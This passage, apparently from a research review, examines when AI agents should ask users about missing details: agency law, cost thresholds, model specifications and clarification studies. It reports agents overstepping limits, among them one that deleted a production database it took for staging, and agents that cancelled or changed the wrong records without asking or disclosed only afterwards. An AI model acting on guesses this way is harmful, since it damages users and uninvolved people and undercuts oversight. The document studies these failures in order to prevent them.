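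In *Gardenhire v. Phoenix Title and Trust Co* (1970), the Arizona Court of Appeals applied this rule to a case that closely resembles acting on an inferred value. William Gardenhire had sold land to buyers who were paying in monthly installments of $200. He told the company handling the payments to send his share of each installment to his former wife as child support. In 1963 the buyers paid off the rest early, and the company sent her $9,749.31 without asking him. He found out a year later, when he tried to stop the payments after learning that the children were in foster care.

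The company had the right recipient, but the instruction didn't clearly cover a lump sum. The court held that the company had a duty to contact Gardenhire before paying the whole amount, and reversed a judgment in the company's favor. The cost rule would give the same result, because a letter to Gardenhire would have cost almost nothing compared with the payment.

Section 44 also lets agents act on what they reasonably believe the principal meant if they have no notice of the facts that make the instruction ambiguous. *R. Rowland & Co. v. Leahy*, a Missouri dispute over a stockbroker's handling of an order, quotes this rule. Older decisions protect agents more. The Supreme Court of Colorado wrote in 1935 that the principal must bear any loss if the agent adopts a reasonable interpretation. According to *Kinnear v. Powell* (1893), a principal can't disown an action when the agent chose a permissible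 reading of ambiguous words in good faith.

The law therefore supports the look-or-ask standard only in part. If a search counts two reservations, the agent has notice of the ambiguity and should ask. If a search returns one reservation and gives no sign of others, a human agent would have a good defence for cancelling it, but the standard still requires an AI agent to ask. If the tool's description states that it returns only the first match, the agent arguably has notice, because it should have read the description.

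The American Law Institute's newer *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) also does not require an agent to be certain of what the principal wants. It gives the agent authority to act when the agent "reasonably believes" that the principal wishes it.

The duty to ask covers what the principal wants, not whether it's wise. The UK Supreme Court made this distinction in a case about payments that fraudsters had tricked bank customers into making. A bank must sometimes make inquiries to avoid making a payment the customer hasn't authorized, but this reasoning doesn't apply when the customer has clearly ordered the payment. By analogy, when the user has named the recipient, an agent has no ambiguity to resolve, though it may have other reasons to warn the user.

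These rules divide losses between people, and a language model can't pay damages. They are still useful here because courts have long had to decide when a helper should have asked, and have given great weight to whether the helper had a sign that something was unclear.

### Where the cost rule and the standard disagree

This table uses the made-up losses from earlier.

| Situation | Cost rule | Look-or-ask standard |
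|---|---|---|
| A full search finds one matching folder to delete | Delete it | Delete it |
| The agent is 85% sure which of two Alexes should get a draft | Save the draft | Save it and mention the other Alex |
| Two folders match, and the agent is 70% sure which to delete | Ask | Ask |
| Two customer accounts match, and the agent is 99.95% sure which to close (L = 1,000) | Close it | Ask |
| A search returns only the first match, and duplicates are rare | Act unless L is very large | Ask every time |

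The example of the two accounts is the best argument against the cost rule. If the agent handles 10,000 such requests, it will close about five accounts that belong to someone else. The cost rule allows this because the losses are equivalent to 5,000 questions and the agent avoids asking 10,000. But the users who made the requests benefit from not being asked, while five strangers lose their accounts. The strangers never agreed to take that risk, and the agent knew each time that another account matched.

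A defender of the cost rule could answer that L should include the stranger's loss, and that closing someone else's account is far worse than asking 1,000 questions. If L is 100,000, the agent would need to be 99.999% confident to act. No developer could verify confidence that high, so the agent would have to ask whenever two accounts matched. In practice, a cost rule that gives enough weight to other people's property leads to the same decision as the look-or-ask standard.

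The standard works badly when a search returns only the first match. Suppose one request in 1,000 has a duplicate, and the first match is wrong in half of those cases. An agent that never asks will choose wrongly once in 2,000 requests. An agent that follows the standard will ask 2,000 questions to prevent that one mistake, which is worthwhile only if the mistake does more harm than asking 2,000 questions.

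Zhao and colleagues accept this result and attribute the problem to the search tool. If the tool reports how many records match, the agent can act on the 999 requests without a duplicate and ask about the other one. That is clearly better when a developer can change the tool. When nobody can, for example because another company runs it, asking every customer about such a rare problem seems excessive unless a mistake would cause a serious loss.

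The standard also depends on the agent recognizing which claims its action assumes. Zhao and colleagues tested claims that only one record fits and that a record is empty. They say their study doesn't cover claims about ownership or authority. At PocketOS, the crucial claim was that only the staging environment used the volume. If the agent never considered this claim, neither the standard nor the cost rule would have made it check.

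### Undoing an action

An undo option reduces the loss from a mistake, but only if someone notices the mistake in time. Let d be the probability that they do, u the cost of undoing the action, and F the full loss if nobody does. Then:

L = d × u + (1 − d) × F

For example, a mistaken deletion might have a full loss of 1,000, but a loss of only 5 if the user undoes it. If users notice half the mistakes in time, L is about 500, and the agent still needs to be 99.8% sure. If they notice 99% of them, L is about 15 and 93% is enough. An undo option therefore makes little difference if users don't notice mistakes in time.

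This is a good reason for the "disclosed" condition, since telling the user about the doubt makes them more likely to notice. But in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, earlier agents that could undo an action acted more often and seldom mentioned the other match. Some also disclosed it too late. When the cancellation was permanent and the search counted two reservations, Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the other match in 63% of the runs where it acted, but only after cancelling.

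Some actions are also harder to reverse than they look. If an agent shares a file with the wrong Alex, the user can withdraw access, but that person may already have read it.

Disclosure to the user is a weaker safeguard when the record belongs to someone else. The look-or-ask standard requires that the agent tell the user and that the user be able to object. But if the agent suspends the wrong customer's account, the person with a reason to object is that customer, who isn't in the conversation. The user may not know or care whether the agent chose correctly. So although the standard protects strangers better than the cost rule does, telling the user shouldn't be enough to justify changing a stranger's record.

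Asking can also harm a stranger, by revealing their information to the user. Agents in the retail test often read out another customer's street while asking which address was right.

The look-or-ask standard suits permanent actions and anything that could affect another person's records, because the losses are large and the probabilities are hard to verify. The cost rule works better for the user's own drafts, searches and easily restored files, where it avoids many pointless questions. In both cases, the agent should run quick lookups first.

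### When nobody is there to answer

Agents often work overnight or on a schedule, when a question may go unanswered for hours. Let D be the cost of leaving the step undone until someone can reply. The agent should then act only if:

p > 1 − D/L

Suppose an agent is running overnight on a server whose disk is filling up. The user has told it to delete the "old exports" folder if space runs low, but two folders fit that description, and deleting the wrong one would cost 1,000. If waiting until morning would cost 20, the agent needs to be 98% sure which folder the user meant before deleting it. If waiting would cost 400 because a full disk would stop a shop from taking orders, 60% is enough.

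The threshold of 60% applies only if deleting a folder is the agent's only way to prevent the outage. Whichever folder the user meant, the agent could move one of them to another disk instead. That might free the same space, and the harm from a mistake would then be perhaps 5. Horvitz recommended this kind of compromise, "doing less" but doing it correctly. When LookOut couldn't work out the time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user.

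LookOut also treated silence as a no. If the user didn't answer its question, it waited for a while, longer if they seemed likely to want help, and then apologized and disappeared. An unanswered question doesn't meet the look-or-ask standard either, because the claim is still unresolved. But the standard has no exception for emergencies, so an agent that followed it strictly and couldn't move the folder would have to let the disk fill up.

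Agency law has an exception that lets someone bind an owner without permission. A commercial-law textbook from Thomson Reuters lists four conditions for it: the person has been entrusted with the owner's property, the action is commercially necessary, contacting the owner is impossible or extremely difficult, and the person acts in good faith. In 1936, the Louisiana Court of Appeal applied a similar principle to an employee who had no general authority to arrange medical care. Because an injured person needed immediate treatment, the employee could commit the employer to pay for it.

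Courts enforce the condition about contacting the owner. LawTeacher's *Agency by Necessity Law* describes a carrier that sold a cargo of tomatoes because some had gone bad and it thought the rest wouldn't be saleable by the time they reached the market. The carrier had to pay damages because it could have asked the owner for instructions when the ship reached port.

Likewise, an AI agent should make a real attempt to reach someone before it treats a run as unattended. Posting a question in a chat window that nobody is watching is a weak attempt if the agent could also send a phone notification or contact the engineer on call. The condition of necessity is just as important, because an agent that estimates D for itself could exaggerate the urgency. The PocketOS agent had found mismatched credentials in a test environment, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that fixing them was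 urgent.

If the agent has to stop, it can usually first finish the parts of the task that don't depend on the missing value. It should also leave the user a question that lists the candidate values it found and what it has checked, so that one reply is enough to continue.

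## What developers tell their models to do about missing details

Most developers write their guidance in prose, and the model has to judge how it applies to a particular request. Few calculate a threshold such as 1 − q/L. The broadest guidance is in model specifications, which describe how a company wants its models to behave. Anthropic calls its specification a constitution. Companies also publish advice for developers who build agents, and developers add instructions to the descriptions of individual tools. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that little independent guidance exists on writing a specification, so each company has largely worked out its own approach.

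### OpenAI's rules of October 2025

In the Model Spec of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". This is meant to prevent misunderstandings such as an assistant deleting all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop".

That example is easy because hardly anyone who says this wants to lose every file. It would be harder if the agent deleted only old screenshots, which some users would want gone and others would want to keep. For unclear requests, OpenAI generally tells its models to give "a robust answer or a safe guess" if possible, stating assumptions and asking questions where appropriate. Moving the screenshots into a new folder would be a safe guess, since the user can still delete them later. The Alex email has no equally good option. Sending it to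 both people could show Kumar an internal document, so an unsent draft is the closest to a safe guess.

OpenAI is stricter about agents. It tells them to minimize the "expected irreversible costs" of a misunderstanding when the user's goals are unclear. This quantity resembles the expected loss in the cost rule, (1 − p)L, but it counts only irreversible harm and leaves out the burden of asking. On its own, the instruction would make an agent ask before any permanent deletion it had the slightest doubt about. But OpenAI also tells the model to assume that users want what an average, reasonable person would want, and to avoid "unnecessary or trivial clarifying questions". It gives no figures for balancing these instructions, so the model in effect sets q and L itself.

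Assuming the user wants what an average person would want helps an agent infer preferences. Most travellers prefer a direct flight, so an agent can reasonably look for one. But the assumption is useless for working out which person the user means, such as Alex Chen or Alex Kumar.

For longer tasks, OpenAI wants the agent and the user to agree on a scope that sets out which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must stop for approval. In one of the Model Spec's examples, a user asks for a business trip to London on March 15–18, with flights from San Francisco and a hotel near Canary Wharf, all booked through a saved travel account. Before booking, the model lists its plan and asks whether it is right. The plan includes non-stop flights, a total budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline for completing the reservations.

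The user hadn't mentioned a budget or a deadline. Unless the saved account contains a spending limit, the model invented the $4,000 limit, which does no harm if the user notices and corrects it. The model labels only the non-stop flights as an assumption. It also has the traveller arrive in London on March 15, which usually means leaving San Francisco on the 14th, and the user might not realise that the request left this open. The plan would be safer if it marked every value the user hadn't supplied.

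In another example, a user asks the model to unsubscribe from newsletters they don't read and delete old promotional emails. OpenAI's preferred reply offers to show a list of unopened newsletters first, and to archive the promotions instead of deleting them. Archiving is a good substitute because it clears the inbox and the user can reverse it. But the model could have searched for the newsletters before replying, since searching changes nothing. The user could then have reviewed and approved the list right away, without first having to agree that the model should make one.

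An agreed scope doesn't help if the agent is wrong about what falls inside it. Even if PocketOS had limited its agent to the staging environment, it could still have lost its database, because the agent treated the volume as part of staging.

### What changed in October 2026

OpenAI replaced these rules on 29 October 2026 because, according to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. The new version has five main values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI calls faithfulness to intent the foundation, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, describes faithfulness as understanding what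 people want instead of following their instructions word for word.

The new text also limits how far a model may go in guessing. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about users who might regret a choice, such as sending an angry email. The model can raise the concern, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user might decide as a decision the user has already made. The same reasoning plausibly applies to missing details. If an agent predicts with 90% confidence that the user meant Chen, it shouldn't later treat Chen as a recipient the user chose.

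Mowshowitz reports that when a request is ambiguous, the model should cover all the possibilities if it can, and otherwise seek clarification or offer a safer alternative as needed. This is close to the 2025 rule, and he considers the two versions similar in philosophy and practice. The changes that matter most for agents concern context and side effects.

A new subsection of OpenAI's Model Spec, "consider context carefully", covers how the model should use earlier conversations, memories and other evidence to work out what the user wants. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) adds that this includes context from tools. The model should use such evidence without overgeneralizing from it, overriding the details of the request or revealing private information. For example, if a user has sent every previous launch document to Chen, that is good evidence that the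 next one should go to Chen too. It is much weaker evidence if the user now asks for the customer version, because Kumar works with customers.

OpenAI also names one preference the model should not infer. Newsroom America reports that users can explicitly ask the model to argue from a particular perspective, but it shouldn't assume they want this just because it thinks they would like to hear it. OpenAI could write a similar rule for payees or files to be deleted, which would leave much less to the model's judgment than "as appropriate" does.

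OpenAI has given less authority to its rule on controlling side effects. In 2025 it was a "root" rule, which neither users nor developers could override. It is now a user-level rule, which a user can override only explicitly, so an agent can't infer from a series of quick approvals that the user no longer cares about deletions. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports that, according to Claude Opus, it has no practical effect, given what users could already do.

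People outside the conversation may now have less protection. Under the 2025 rule, agents were supposed to prefer actions that caused minimal disruption to non-users as well as users. If that protection is still part of the side-effects rule, a user can now waive it for them. Under the value of care, the model should still consider everyone affected, but that value doesn't specify when the model must ask.

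A related instruction, which remains at root level, is that the model must treat side effects as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. This guards against a mistake similar to the one at PocketOS, although a staging environment isn't quite a simulation or a test.

The new version also combines two kinds of failure. In 2025, OpenAI distinguished between pursuing the wrong goal, which included misunderstanding the task, and making a mistake while carrying it out. Both now seem to fall under "failures originating with GPT". Mowshowitz would have kept them separate, and the distinction is useful for missing details. A clarifying question can correct a misunderstanding about which folder the user meant, but it won't fix a script that deletes the wrong files because it follows links.

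Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers", meaning that several considerations point to the same response. Such examples don't teach a model what to do when the considerations conflict. The desktop example from 2025 has the same weakness. A more useful example would show an agent that is fairly sure which of two folders the user meant, when the user has asked it not to interrupt.

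OpenAI's broader goals don't settle such a case either. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the preamble should help when it is unclear how to apply the Spec. But the preamble to the 2025 version includes both empowering users and preventing serious harm, the two aims in conflict here.

An earlier update, from 18 August 2026, clarified how the model should handle "false or unsupported premises", according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). This could cover a request to delete a folder that the user wrongly believes is empty, although the release note doesn't mention tool calls.

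### Anthropic, Google and Microsoft

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. It says that waiting for a person during long autonomous tasks can waste a lot of time. Claude should look for ways to limit this, for instance by asking a question and continuing with other work, or by making its choices clear and reversible. The constitution also tells Claude to be especially careful just before a destructive action, when pausing is most likely to be worth the delay.

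Anthropic's guidance is closer to the cost rule than OpenAI's 2025 wording, because it tells the model to weigh what is lost by waiting against the harm from a mistake. It also covers agents running unattended. But Anthropic gives no threshold either, and it relies even more on the model's judgment. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue.

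Models from the same company can also handle the same missing detail differently, as Opus and Sonnet do in Anthropic's weather example. A developer who switches to a cheaper model may find that it asks fewer questions, even if the instructions stay the same.

Google's function-calling guide for its Gemini models, as of 2025, advised developers to tell the model to ask clarifying questions if needed. It also recommended checking with the user before running a call with significant consequences, such as placing an order. In sample instructions published for Gemini 3, Google treated a missing optional parameter as a low risk in exploratory tasks such as searches, and told the model to prefer calling the tool over asking. The restriction to exploratory tasks is important because the attachment in the Alex email is optional too, and sending the email without it would defeat the purpose.

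OpenAI has published sample prompts that give models opposite instructions about missing details. One in its 2023 function-calling tutorial told the model not to make assumptions about argument values and to ask if a request was ambiguous. Another, in its August 2025 guide to prompting GPT-5, was for developers who wanted more persistent agents. It told the model not to stop for clarification, but to act on the most reasonable assumption and report it afterwards. A report comes too late to help after a permanent deletion, and the guide deals with this by advising developers to set each tool's threshold for asking separately, so that an agent asks much more readily before a payment or deletion than before a search.

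The advice is older than language-model agents. Microsoft's *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi et al., 2019) tells designers to have a system clarify what the user wants, or do less, when it is uncertain about the user's goal. For example, a voice assistant that is unsure whom to call should ask which contact the user meant. Product designers can build that question into the software, whereas a model specification has to rely on the model to notice the uncertainty.

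All these companies accept that an agent must fill in some details, and they want more caution when a mistake would be serious. They differ most on what an agent should do when asking would interrupt its work. OpenAI's persistence prompt encourages the agent to carry on, while Anthropic's constitution encourages it to look for useful work that doesn't depend on the answer. The most practical approach seems to be for developers to set a threshold for asking the user for each tool, since they know which tools delete things and the model then doesn't have to work out the stakes each time.

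### Instructions in a tool's description

A tool's description is a natural place to say when a model may infer a missing detail. The work-management company monday.com uses one to tell models not to infer IDs before a deletion. Every agent that uses the tool receives the instruction, which names the argument that should not be inferred.

Its wording still doesn't cover searches that return more than one match. Users rarely know the ID of a board or item, so an agent normally has to look it up. If a search returns two boards called "Launch" and the agent copies the ID of one, it may treat the instruction as satisfied even though it guessed the board. A better instruction would also tell the agent to ask if more than one record fits the user's description.

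An instruction's authority depends partly on where it appears. In OpenAI's 2025 Spec, tool documentation appears in system or developer messages, which outrank the user's. Text returned by a tool has no authority by default. A warning in a tool's description should therefore carry more weight than the same sentence in a search result, which the model should treat only as information.

Models don't always give tool descriptions much weight. In the reservation tests by Zhao and colleagues, the newest models often acted even though the tool's description said that the search returned only one match. That description stated a limitation and left the model to draw the conclusion, so a direct instruction like monday.com's might work better. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the two approaches.

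### Whether models follow the guidance

OpenAI acknowledged in both the 2025 and 2026 versions of the Spec that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it. On its alignment blog, OpenAI reports that newer models follow the Spec better than older ones, and that the later GPT-5 models score in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance. It expected some increase because the Spec had changed since it trained the older models, but it also attributes part of the improvement to better alignment.

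An overall score is weak evidence of how well a model deals with missing details. It combines many kinds of behavior, including honesty and the handling of sensitive situations, so a model could score in the high 80s and still guess recipients badly. The figures also predate the October 2026 revision and the GPT-6 models.

The reservation tests are more relevant, although Zhao and colleagues didn't design them to test either company's guidance. When the search listed or counted two matches, the newest Claude and GPT models never cancelled a reservation without asking. Both companies tell their models to ask in such cases, but other training could have produced the same behavior. A better test would give a model the same request with and without the relevant passage, and separately vary the model's confidence and the harm from a mistake, to show whether "as appropriate" corresponds to any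 consistent threshold.

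## Choosing the question, and how carefully people answer

An agent that decides to ask the user something must also choose which question to ask. "Which Alex?", "Which version?" and "Shall I send this?" each take the user a few seconds to answer, but the answers resolve different amounts of uncertainty, and people answer some more carefully than others.

### Which question narrows the choice most

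Suppose the agent has found both Alexes and all three files, and gives the six possible emails these made-up probabilities:

| | Early draft | Internal version | Customer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Chen (launch team) | 5% | 50% | 5% |
| Alex Kumar (customer success) | 1% | 4% | 35% |

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is counted in bits:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each possibility. Two equally likely possibilities give 1 bit, and a certainty gives 0. The value of a question is its expected information gain, which is the entropy now minus the average entropy left after the user answers:

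gain = H(now) − Σ P(answer) × H(after that answer)

| Question | Bits removed | Bits left | Chance that the best guess is then right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.71 | 50% |
| Which Alex? | 0.97 | 0.74 | 85% |
| Which version? | 1.25 | 0.46 | 90% |

Asking about the version removes more uncertainty than asking about the recipient, partly because there are three versions and only two people. Knowing the version also helps identify the recipient, since a user who wants the customer version probably means Kumar.

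But this calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose that emailing the wrong person is as bad as asking 100 questions, and sending the right person the wrong version is as bad as asking 5. If the agent asks only about the version, it still has a 10% chance of choosing the wrong person, an expected loss of 10 questions. If it asks only about the person, it has a 15% chance of choosing the wrong version, an expected loss of 0.75 questions. So it should ask which Alex, even though the answer removes fewer bits of uncertainty. It can then guess the version, because asking a second question would be worse than the expected loss of 0.75 questions from guessing.

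### Two methods for choosing questions

Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, built SAGE-Agent, which scores each question by how much it would improve the tool call. A language model drafts possible calls, marks the arguments it can't fill in, and proposes questions about them. If an argument could still take any of n values, the method gives each value a probability of 1/n. It multiplies these probabilities across the arguments to get the probability of a whole call, then scores each question:

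score = expected rise in the best call's probability − λ × (times the agent has already asked about those arguments)

The agent asks the question with the highest score and acts once that score is less than a tenth of the best call's probability. The researchers set λ to 0.5, so a second question about the same argument would have to raise the probability by more than 50 percentage points.

For the Alex email, the best call starts with a probability of 1/6. Asking about the person would raise it to 1/3 and asking about the version to 1/2, so this method would also ask about the version. It ignores how bad each mistake would be, and it gives Chen and Kumar equal chances whatever their jobs suggest. Its strength is avoiding questions that the records already answer. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants to call "Alex from work" and has two contacts named Alex, but only one has a work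 number, so the agent doesn't need to ask.

Suri and colleagues tested the method on 716 requests in areas such as travel booking and file management, with a language model simulating the user. They created many of the ambiguous requests by hiding up to three arguments of a successful tool call and having GPT-4o reword the request without them. These results are for agents built on GPT-4o.

| Agent | Correct calls, ambiguous requests | Questions per ambiguous task | Questions per complete task |
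|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent that can ask questions | 42.9% | 2.68 | 2.15 |
| The same, prompted with the tools' schemas | 55.7% | 2.56 | 2.10 |
| SAGE-Agent | 59.7% | 1.39 | 1.08 |

The drop in questions is a firmer result than the four-point gain over the schema prompt, which is small compared with how much scores varied between tasks. SAGE-Agent still asked roughly one unnecessary question per task when the request was already complete.

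Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a separate model to do the asking. This "clarifier" has 1.7 billion parameters. It watches another agent's tool calls and decides after each one whether to ask the user something. Calculating the expected gain over everything a user might want is impractical, so the researchers trained it on tasks where they knew the user's goal, and rewarded it for what each exchange revealed:

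reward = log P(goal | conversation, question, answer) − log P(goal | conversation)

Both terms are averages over the tokens of the written goal, and the reward for asking nothing is 0. In one task, a customer wanted to exchange sneakers for gray leather ones in size 10. When the clarifier asked them to confirm the exchange, they repeated what they had already said, and the reward was −0.05. When it asked how they wanted to pay, they gave a gift card number, and the reward was 0.65. The reward is higher for details that are hard to predict, such as a card number, regardless of how much harm a mistake about them would do.

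In early experiments, the clarifier learned to keep asking whether there was any more information, because the simulated customer revealed more of the goal each time. The researchers switched to a stricter simulated customer that answers vague questions with "No, that's all."

The clarifier was trained on retail tasks and tested on 115 other retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Averaged over five agents, it raised the success rate from 23.6% to 27.3% and asked 1.2 questions per task. With an untrained clarifier of 8 billion parameters, which asked 2.6 questions per task, the success rate fell slightly from 23.6% to 23.0%. Most of the trained clarifier's gain came from the airline tasks, where it added fewer than three successes per agent, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

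### Answers that can't separate the candidates

By Bayes' rule, the reward used by Deng and colleagues can also be written as:

log [P(answer | true goal) / P(answer)]

If the user would give the same answer whichever target they meant, the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0. So when two customers share a name and zip code, asking a shopper to confirm both details won't help the agent tell which one the shopper is, however clear the reply.

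In the retail test by Zhao and colleagues, most of the simulated shoppers had no way to identify their account. The two newest models made 14 wrong changes after questioning the account. In ten of these cases, the agent had accepted an answer that couldn't have settled the question. In the other four, the shopper had told the agent to continue with an account that the agent had already described as verified.

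The 13 earlier agents did something similar even when the lookup returned both accounts. They made 86 wrong changes, 67 of them after asking the shopper about the account. In 36 of those 67 cases, the shopper had confirmed the agent's choice, and in another 28 the shopper had given a detail that belonged to the wrong account. The shoppers' instructions contained no email address, but shoppers often picked one when an agent read out the addresses on file. Real customers would usually recognize their own address, so the simulation probably exaggerates this problem. Still, people who can't tell the listed options apart are likely to guess, and the agent may then treat the guess as fact.

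So an agent should ask for a detail that differs between the candidates and that the user is likely to know. For the Alex email, it could ask, "Chen on the launch team or Kumar in customer success?" Employee numbers would also distinguish the two, but the user probably doesn't know them. *Asking What Matters* (2026) similarly finds that, in software tasks, good questions ask for information that affects success and that users can realistically provide. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on these two criteria matched GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions, although a language model did the judging.

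### What too many questions cost

Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, counted each question as 1 unit of burden, plus up to 1 unit if it is hard to read and up to 1 more if it wasn't worth asking, for example because the agent could have looked up the answer. A language model assigns the two additional amounts.

To check this measure, two professional annotators compared pairs of conversations. When both conversations had the same number of questions, the annotators found the one that scored higher on the measure more tiring in 75% of the judgments where they saw a difference. A score for whether the questions were worth asking matched their judgments almost as often on its own, at 73.6%. The number of words in the questions matched them 56.7% of the time, little better than chance. Pointless questions seem to tire people more than long ones do. But the annotators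 were reading other people's conversations, which may feel different from being interrupted at work.

The researchers then limited eight models to one, two or three optional questions per customer service or shopping task. Without a limit, the agents asked 2.84 on average.

| Question limit | Reduction in attention cost | Loss of task score (out of 100) | Share of the benefit of asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|
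| 1 | 73% | 7.1 points | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 points | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 points | 80% |

Under the limits, the agents kept 86% to 94% of their total score, but this overstates how well the limits work, because agents earned much of that score without asking anything. With a limit of one question, they lost about half of the score that asking added. Simply telling the agents to ask sparingly reduced the cost by only 16%.

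Models differed greatly in how much they gained from asking. On telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per task and gained 5.5 points over not asking, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. A single limit on questions for all models would therefore restrict the ones that ask well.

Checking each question against a record of the user's earlier answers reduced the cost by another 13% at the same limits. The check removed 20% of the least valuable questions and only 5% of the most valuable. But on shopping tasks it sometimes blocked useful questions because it treated options listed on a product page as preferences the user had stated.

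Asking too few good questions can be a bigger problem for agents than asking too many bad ones. In these tests, each shopper held back about seven requirements, and agents discovered only 31% of them even with no limit on questions.

Extra questions can also confuse the agent. When Deng and colleagues raised the limit on questions for one of their weaker agents, its success rate rose from about 15% to over 21%, then leveled off or fell at higher limits. They suggest that redundant exchanges distract the agent from the task.

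### Asking everything at the start

An agent could ask all its questions before it begins, so the user can then leave it alone. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested how much early answers matter by giving the agent the missing detail in 84 tasks after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions the task normally required. The table shows the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded on a set of tool-use tasks.

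| When the agent got the detail | Missing goal | Missing input |
|---|---|---|
| In the original request | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| After 10% | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

A goal is what the agent should produce, and an input is the data source it should use. The input tasks are closer to inferring a target, such as which file to open. Gulati and colleagues conclude that asking about inputs stays useful until about halfway through a task, but in these results most of the benefit is gone by 30%. The smallest groups contained only a handful of tasks, so modest differences between rows may be due to chance. Even so, the results are a good reason for agents to ask early about anything that determines the rest of the work.

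The experiment doesn't show that agents should put every question into one opening message, because it supplied one kind of missing detail at a time. Zhang and colleagues' readability scoring penalizes messages that bundle several requests. An agent also can't ask a useful question about something it hasn't found yet. It has to search the files before it can offer a choice of three launch documents, and the PocketOS agent couldn't have asked about deleting a volume before it thought of doing so.

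A sensible compromise is for the agent to run quick lookups first, then ask in one batch about the few details that affect most of the task, and save later questions for choices that emerge along the way. Models seem to need help with this timing. When Gulati and colleagues let three models ask freely in enterprise tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models have since replaced all three.

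### Why approval is weaker than an answer

A clarifying question asks the user to supply or select a value, while a confirmation prompt asks them to approve an action with the values already filled in. If the user has only two contacts named Alex, "Chen or Kumar?" and "Send this to Chen?" could give the agent the same information, because a user who reads the second question carefully and answers "no" means Kumar. But the user can approve an email to Chen without reading the name, whereas choosing between two names requires them to think about which person they meant.

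Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. This gap doesn't prove that people read plans more carefully, because most prompts concern routine commands that deserve approval, and users may reject a plan just to change one of its many choices. But many users do find the prompts a nuisance. About 62% have turned them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with them turned off.

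Anthropic also ran a controlled study through a research vendor. It paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment, and once in each session it replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. They caught 143 of the commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of them (89%). The check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers caught 6 that the check had missed. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

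If the user in the Alex example noticed a wrong recipient 13.6% of the time and never rejected a right one, their approval would raise the chance that Chen is correct from 60% to only 63%. The confirmation prompt would remove 0.08 bits of uncertainty, compared with 0.97 bits for a careful answer to "Which Alex?"

The true figure for inferred targets could be higher or lower. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and an email to the wrong Alex may be harder to spot because it looks normal. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the study while announcing that the automatic check would replace manual approval as the default. The most useful finding for designers is that attention fell over a session, which suggests that each unnecessary prompt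 makes the next one less effective.

The 89% also doesn't mean the check is better than careful review. An earlier version missed 17% of the 52 real overeager actions in Anthropic's collection, and Anthropic acknowledged that switching to it could be a step backward for someone who reviews every action carefully.

### Less checking after a clarifying question

Clarifying questions can also make people less careful later on. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions before answering. Each person received three answers, two of which broke a stated requirement. For example, someone who needed a lock within a week might tell the assistant that they wanted to install it themselves, and get a lock that they could install but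 that would take two weeks to arrive.

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a flawed answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Part of the higher acceptance may be reasonable, because the assistant used people's replies to fit its answers to their preferences. When it asked no questions, it picked those preferences at random, which gave people another reason to ask for changes. But people who had answered questions accepted 60% of the answers with a mistake in a part of the decision they had been asked about, and 43% of those with a mistake elsewhere. The assistant had followed their preferences in both cases, so a better fit is a less likely explanation for this difference.

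These people were reviewing recommendations, so the effect may differ for an agent that acts. If it carries over, a user who has just told the agent to send Kumar the customer version may be especially likely to miss that the attached copy is out of date. So the agent should check that the attachment is current rather than rely on the user to notice the mistake in a final confirmation prompt.

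## Checks that run before an action is carried out

An agent will only ask the user a question if it notices that it has a choice to make, so one that picks Alex Chen without considering Alex Kumar won't ask. A gate is a check outside the agent's own reasoning that can stop a tool call before it runs, so it can catch this kind of mistake. Some gates compare the possible targets or trace where each value came from. Others check whether the user authorized the action or what it would change. Any of them can allow an action on the wrong target or block a correct one.

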